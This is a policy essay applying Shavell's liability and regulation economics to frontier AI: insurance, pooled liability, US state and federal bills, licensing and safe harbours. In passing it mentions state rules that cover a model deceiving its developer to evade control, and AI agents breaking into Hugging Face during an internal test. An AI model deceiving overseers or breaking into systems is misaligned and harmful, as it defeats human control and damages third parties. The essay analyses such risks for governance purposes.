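Insurance could turn an unpayable loss into an affordable annual cost. But an injurer whose assets are smaller than the potential harm has little reason to buy it, because part of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 of assets might cause $100,000 of harm, so seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that this person would never have to bear. Governments therefore have to make insurance compulsory if they want such injurers to have it.

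Compulsory insurance makes injurers pay for the expected harm, so they no longer undertake activities whose dangers outweigh the benefits. If the insurer can observe how much care an injurer takes and lowers the premium for taking more, Shavell finds that the injurer takes the right amount. If the insurer cannot observe care and covers the whole loss, the injurer has no financial reason to take any. An insurer of nuclear plants, for instance, can check whether a safety device is present more easily than whether the operators are well trained. An insurer of AI developers could probably check who has access to a model, but would find it harder to judge whether the developer's tests had missed a dangerous ability.

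A government could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst possible accident. A chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 might have to close because it lacked $2 million in assets. His *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions to the Judgment-Proof Problem* (2005) again finds that an insurance requirement strengthens incentives to take care when insurers can observe it and weakens them when they cannot. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites that article and later work for the idea that asset requirements may be better when injurers mainly control the probability of an accident, while insurance may be better when they mainly control its size.

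Environmental law provides some evidence that these problems are real. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) estimates that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980, as firms moved hazardous work into companies with little to lose. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a Texas rule that made oil and gas producers post bonds, which the state could use if they failed to clean up their wells. After the rule took effect, small producers cut output and their environmental performance improved substantially, while most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. This is good evidence that making firms put up money in advance changes their behaviour. But the standard bonds for a producer's whole set of wells ranged from $25,000 to $250,000,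 amounts that a bank or insurer can easily guarantee.

Nobody could guarantee payment of $10 trillion in damages. A fair premium for the model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe would be only $100 million, which a large developer could afford. But the whole US property and casualty insurance industry has roughly $1 trillion of capital, so the insurer would be judgment-proof too. If the insurer capped its cover at $50 billion, as insurers normally would in some form, the fair premium would fall to $500,000, and the developer would again face almost none of the expected cost. A law that required full cover would prevent the model's release, however valuable that release was.

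Insurance with a limit can still make a developer more careful if the insurer demands precautions that also help prevent disasters that exceed the limit. Weil wants the required cover to increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer could release a model only by persuading an insurer to cover it or investors to provide enough capital to self-insure. Van der Merwe and his co-authors warn that the developers most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger. Weil's requirement would also address this problem, because an underwriter would give a more cautious second opinion.

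*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a single specialised insurer that would cover only the leading developers' catastrophic risks, preferably one that the developers own jointly. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owned. A joint insurer could pay for safety research that benefits every developer and that none of them would fund adequately alone. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company in the AI insurance business, though the company did not fund the research. His proposal would give the insurer better reasons to inspect developers than an ordinary policy would, but it would not supply the trillions still needed to compensate for a catastrophe.

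### Sharing the loss

The American nuclear industry has a similar pooled scheme. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its amendments, each nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers total roughly $16 billion, which caps the operators' liability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, draws lessons for AI from this precedent and argues that developers should bear more of the liability as models become more autonomous, because the businesses using the models can then do less to prevent harm.

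Sixteen billion dollars is 0.16% of the loss in the million-death case. A pool of AI developers could be much larger, but Weil objects to the cap itself. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so it does little harm if the public bears the remaining risk. They do not know how to make frontier AI safe, and a cap would remove part of the developer's incentive to find out. His objection is sound where the developer could pay more than the cap. For losses beyond what the developer could pay, the cap changes little, because the public already bears that risk.

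*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a different kind of pool, in which the other frontier developers would pay what the responsible one could not. Five developers worth $1.75 trillion each would have $8.75 trillion between them, and if they acted as a single company, the multiplier would fall from 5.7 to 1.1. But a catastrophe would reduce the value of all five, and the developer most likely to cause it would have no more to lose than before. The five are also competitors. Each would have a strong reason to watch the others but could do little about a rival's carelessness without the right to inspect the rival's models and object to a release. Those rights could also help the five keep out new competitors.

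Safety regulation does not depend on finding someone rich enough to pay for the harm, because a developer must meet the requirements before it acts. But Shavell notes that the regulator has to know what to require, and that a firm that complies still does not pay for the remaining harm, so it may do too much of the dangerous activity. In the million-death case, this distortion shrinks along with the risk. If regulation cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the gap between the expected harm and the owners' largest possible expected loss would fall from $82.5 million to $8.25 million per release.

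## Licensing and safety laws: who knows the risk

A safety requirement works only if someone knows enough to set it and check it. Checking that a company has published a document takes almost no technical knowledge, while deciding whether a new AI model is safe to release takes a great deal. American laws and bills for frontier developers range from the first kind of requirement to the second. These laws and bills are a small part of AI legislation. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, on subjects including deepfakes and biased decision-making, and almost 150 that became law.

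### Publication, audit and approval

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the least knowledge from officials. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents. The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The developer writes the framework itself, so no official has to decide what a good one contains. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach among American states and other countries.

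These laws hardly set a standard of care in Shavell's sense. They mainly get information out of the company, which can strengthen liability. If a company broke a promise in its safety framework, a plaintiff could use that as evidence of negligence, and victims could learn from an incident report whom to sue.

What developers must report depends on how the law defines an incident. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report another like it. Definitions can also take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on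 reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised without knowing whether they were the right tests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors.

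Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require much more knowledge. It would create a licensing system under which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so someone would have to judge the model itself. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, in a statement that Targeted News Service carried.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent verification organisations, not the government, to do the testing. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the original FRONTIER Act for this design. The original bill would license these organisations to judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, so Congress would not have to write technical standards into law.

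Neither bill had passed by 4 December. Both will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

### Joint use in the SAFE AI Act

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Shavell called the joint use of liability and safety regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill in November. Their announcement lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

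The later discussion draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three federal bills, but note that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

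In Shavell's model, liability and regulation complement each other because parties differ in how much harm they might do. Another reason to combine them, suggested by the SAFE AI Act, is that one developer can cause both small and enormous harms. Liability for unintended actions would give a company like Hugging Face a claim that negligence law might deny it, if the final text covers financial loss. A developer could pay such claims, so they would affect its behaviour. It could not pay for a million deaths, so preventing harm on that scale would depend on the evaluators and standards.

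Other lawmakers have considered similar combinations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block releases. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

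### What developers know and what they look for

Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which in Shavell's model favours liability over regulation. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups instead argued for binding regulation on the grounds that neither lawmakers nor the public have "any meaningful insight into what these models can do".

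The letter's position makes more sense if regulation can change what the regulator knows. In Shavell's numerical example, regulation alone costs $1.51 more per party than first-best care, entirely because the regulator cannot tell dangerous parties from safe ones. A rule that forced each party to reveal its risk could save up to that amount. SB 53 and the RAISE Act try to do this at low cost, while putting evaluators inside the company would cost more.

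The other problem with leaving safety to liability is that developers have to look for the risks of their systems to know about them, and the fear of being sued discourages them from looking. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society has little choice but to rely on developers to discover the dangers.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and victims would win damages in one case out of five. The developer would expect to pay $4 million. An investigation would cost $1 million and lead to fixes that halved the risk, but it would also leave records that victims could use to win half their cases. The developer would then expect to pay $5 million in damages, or $6 million including the investigation. It would be $2 million better off not investigating, even though the investigation would prevent $10 million of expected harm.

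If victims won every time, the developer would save $9 million by investigating. The perverse incentive arises only because victims' chances of winning depend on what the developer has written down. Strict liability would make those records matter less, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. A rule requiring investigation would address the incentive more directly, but someone outside the company would have to be able to tell a serious investigation from a token one. Ramakrishnan would give that job to government institutions or neutral experts. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) likewise favours independent monitors inside AI companies.

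### A handful of developers and a risk nobody understands

Shavell's model has a large population of injurers and a risk that either they or the regulator understand. He did not analyse a case like frontier AI, where there are only a handful of developers and nobody yet understands the dangers well, so the rest of this discussion is inference from his model.

Frontier AI has few developers, which helps regulation. In the model, the regulator's main disadvantage is that it must set one standard for everybody. An agency that oversees five companies, rather than thousands of factories, can study each one and set separate requirements.

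A small group of developers produces few accidents to learn from. If 1,000 factories each have a 1% chance of an explosion every year, investigators will have about ten explosions a year to study. If five developers each release 20 models a year, and each release carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, there will be one catastrophe every thousand years on average. Neither the developers nor the regulator could learn the probability from past cases.

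Shared ignorance also removes the reason for regulation in Shavell's extended model, where the regulator knows a part of the harm, h2, that the parties have to guess. When nobody knows h2, the regulator has to guess too, which strengthens Weil's case for rewarding developers that discover new precautions.

Even so, it matters whose estimate of the risk is used. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 per release and five developers' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Under liability, each developer acts on its own estimate, so the most optimistic one ignores nine-tenths of the danger. Because one careless release can cause a catastrophe, the caution of the other four is of limited help. A regulator could avoid this by applying a middling estimate to every developer, but if its estimate were badly wrong, the error would affect all five.

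### The case for approval before release

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a licensing system modelled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types. Developers would need authorisation before starting any training run that would use more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each one to show that the model met it. If the experiments succeeded, the regulator would issue a document stating how the developer could deploy the model and which precautions to maintain.

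Several arguments support the proposal. Few companies can afford to train such models, so the regulator would have few to assess, and developers build them in much the same way. Requiring approval also makes the company that has the evidence responsible for producing it. American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication, despite more than ten million flights a year.

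*Certified Safe* also describes Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that killed over 100 Americans in 1937. Its maker had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs.

The comparison supports licensing only where a good test exists. A laboratory could find the poison in the elixir as soon as someone looked, and aircraft engineers can learn from decades of crashes. *Certified Safe* lists the design of reliable experiments among five major challenges for licensing AI. Another is that a developer might use an unapproved model inside the company. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so a rule that applied only at release would not have prevented the break-in. Authorisation before training or checks before internal use would cover such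 cases.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, opposes a central regulator. He doubts that one agency could keep up with the technology, and he worries about political control over it. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, he expects AI to become a foundational technology, closer to energy than to social media, and hopes that any regulation will be modest. If he is right about AI's importance, an agency that approved models would have power over much of the economy, and officials could use that power for purposes unrelated to safety.

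The regulated companies might also gain influence over the agency, because it would depend on them for information. Companies already try to shape the law. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a leaked draft Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are now. The risk of company influence counts against weak regulation as much as strong regulation, since a company can lobby either for a rule too weak to constrain it or for one that only its rivals would find hard to meet.

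### The cost of enforcement

Shavell returned to administrative cost in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), which compares negligence and regulation as ways of making people meet a standard of behaviour. Under negligence, courts examine behaviour only after harm occurs. Careful parties cause less harm, so courts rarely have to examine them.

In a simple example, a precaution costs a developer $1 million and lowers the chance of an incident from 10% to 2%, and the largest collectible penalty is $100 million. A regulator must randomly inspect at least 1% of developers to make the precaution worthwhile for them. A court has to examine only 10% of incidents, because a careless developer has a 10% chance of causing one. Once every developer takes the precaution, only 2% have incidents, so the court examines 0.2% of developers, one-fifth as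 many as the regulator.

Shavell adds that courts can therefore afford to examine each case in more detail than regulators can.

The advantage disappears for a catastrophe because the penalty would have to be too large. If carelessness led to disaster once in 100,000 releases, a $20 million precaution would be worthwhile to the developer only if it expected to pay at least $2 trillion after a disaster. The developer is worth $1.75 trillion, so it could not pay that much even if a court examined every disaster. An inspector could require the precaution beforehand and enforce it with an ordinary fine.

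Inspection is also cheap when there are few developers. Putting 100 evaluators in each of five companies, at $500,000 a person, would cost a government $250 million a year. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading AI and cloud companies together are spending hundreds of billions.

Delay could cost much more. If a model would bring society $10 billion a year in benefits, holding it back for three months would cost about $2.5 billion. For a catastrophe that would cause $10 trillion in harm, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in 4,000. If the chance was only 1 in 100,000 to begin with, the delay would cost 25 times the entire expected harm. The case for licensing therefore depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. Evaluators who worked alongside the developer during training could shorten the delay.

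A legal deadline would also limit the delay, but it could allow models to be released before testing is complete. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a federal proposal under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests were not finished in time. The requirement would therefore be effective only to the extent that the centre had the staff and tools to meet the deadline.

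### Whether compliance should protect a developer from suit

Shavell treats regulatory standards as minimums that leave liability in place.

In his numerical example, with assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard under joint use is $70 of care, and the average total cost is $94.73. If meeting that standard protected everyone from suit, nobody would spend more than $70, and the average total cost would rise to $120.15 on the reconstructed accident function. The $70 standard was sensible only in combination with liability. With compliance protecting everyone from suit, the regulator could reduce the average total cost to $96.13 by raising the standard to $86.12.

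Schwartzstein and Shleifer, in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2013), defend safe harbours, which reduce or remove a firm's liability if it meets a standard. They argue that because courts make mistakes, a careful firm may abandon an activity that would benefit society for fear of losing in court, especially when most of the benefit goes to others. A regulator that can identify safe firms beforehand can reassure them by limiting their liability. Compliance should rule out liability altogether in some cases and only reduce the damages in others.

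The worthwhile release in the earlier example would earn its developer $30 million and cause $40 million of expected harm even with reasonable care. The developer would cancel the release only if it expected courts to wrongly hold it liable for more than three-quarters of that harm. If the release would earn only $10 million, the developer would cancel it if it expected to be wrongly held liable for just over a quarter. Such errors are plausible in a new and technical field. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has warned that judges lack the expertise to apply liability to AI consistently, although a LawAI blog post responding to him argues that liability is still the best tool for many of AI's risks.

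The case for a safe harbour depends on the standard a developer must meet to qualify. If publishing its own framework were enough, a developer could set the terms of its own immunity. Protection after a thorough independent evaluation would be easier to defend, though the evaluators could still miss something the developer knew.

Ball proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them. Developers that chose to be certified would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A California bill, SB 813, took a similar approach, which The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* summarises as liability shields in exchange for voluntary compliance.

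Private bodies could try different standards and revise them faster than an agency could. But they might also compete for customers by being lenient. The government would then have to notice the leniency and withdraw their licences, which takes some of the technical knowledge that Ball doubts a regulator would have.

Under a voluntary scheme, the developers with the weakest incentive from liability would also have the least reason to seek certification. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year. A rich developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in misuse claims would join. A start-up with $10 million of assets and a 10% chance of a ruinous lawsuit expects to lose only $1 million, so it would stay out.

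### Liability in place of regulation

In September 2026 David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI and crypto czar, shared an interview in which the technology investor Joe Lonsdale argued for holding AI companies liable instead of regulating them. In August, Sacks had objected to a proposal much milder than licensing, a self-regulatory body for AI. He called it a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI", referring to the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). He thought voluntary standards would become mandatory and disadvantage open models.

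Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, replied on 17 September in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause but says this is no argument against regulation. Aviation has both liability and regulation and, in his view, needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the National AI Office, added that cars, drugs and financial services also combine government standards with liability.

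Shavell's model supports Marcus on the main point, though it doesn't show that liability and regulation are both always necessary. If developers knew their risks, were always sued and could always pay damages, Lonsdale and Sacks would be right. Marcus also goes too far in calling liability "pointless" without the right regulation, because Character.AI added safeguards after families sued it.

Ten days later, Kessler (2026) offered an opposing example in *The Real AI Fear*. BMW and Mercedes had won German approval for cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but both paused the rollout in 2026. The companies cited costs, but Kessler believes the real reason was that they, not the driver, would be liable for crashes. Even if he is right, the cars had first needed a regulator's approval, so the example shows liability adding to regulation. Carmakers are also easy to identify after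 a crash and can usually pay for the damage.

Marcus had argued the same question in the Senate in May 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies. Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley replied that the threat of it is powerful. That is true for a company that expects to still be in business, and able to pay, when the court rules. By 2026, according to Marcus, Hawley wanted both liability and regulation.
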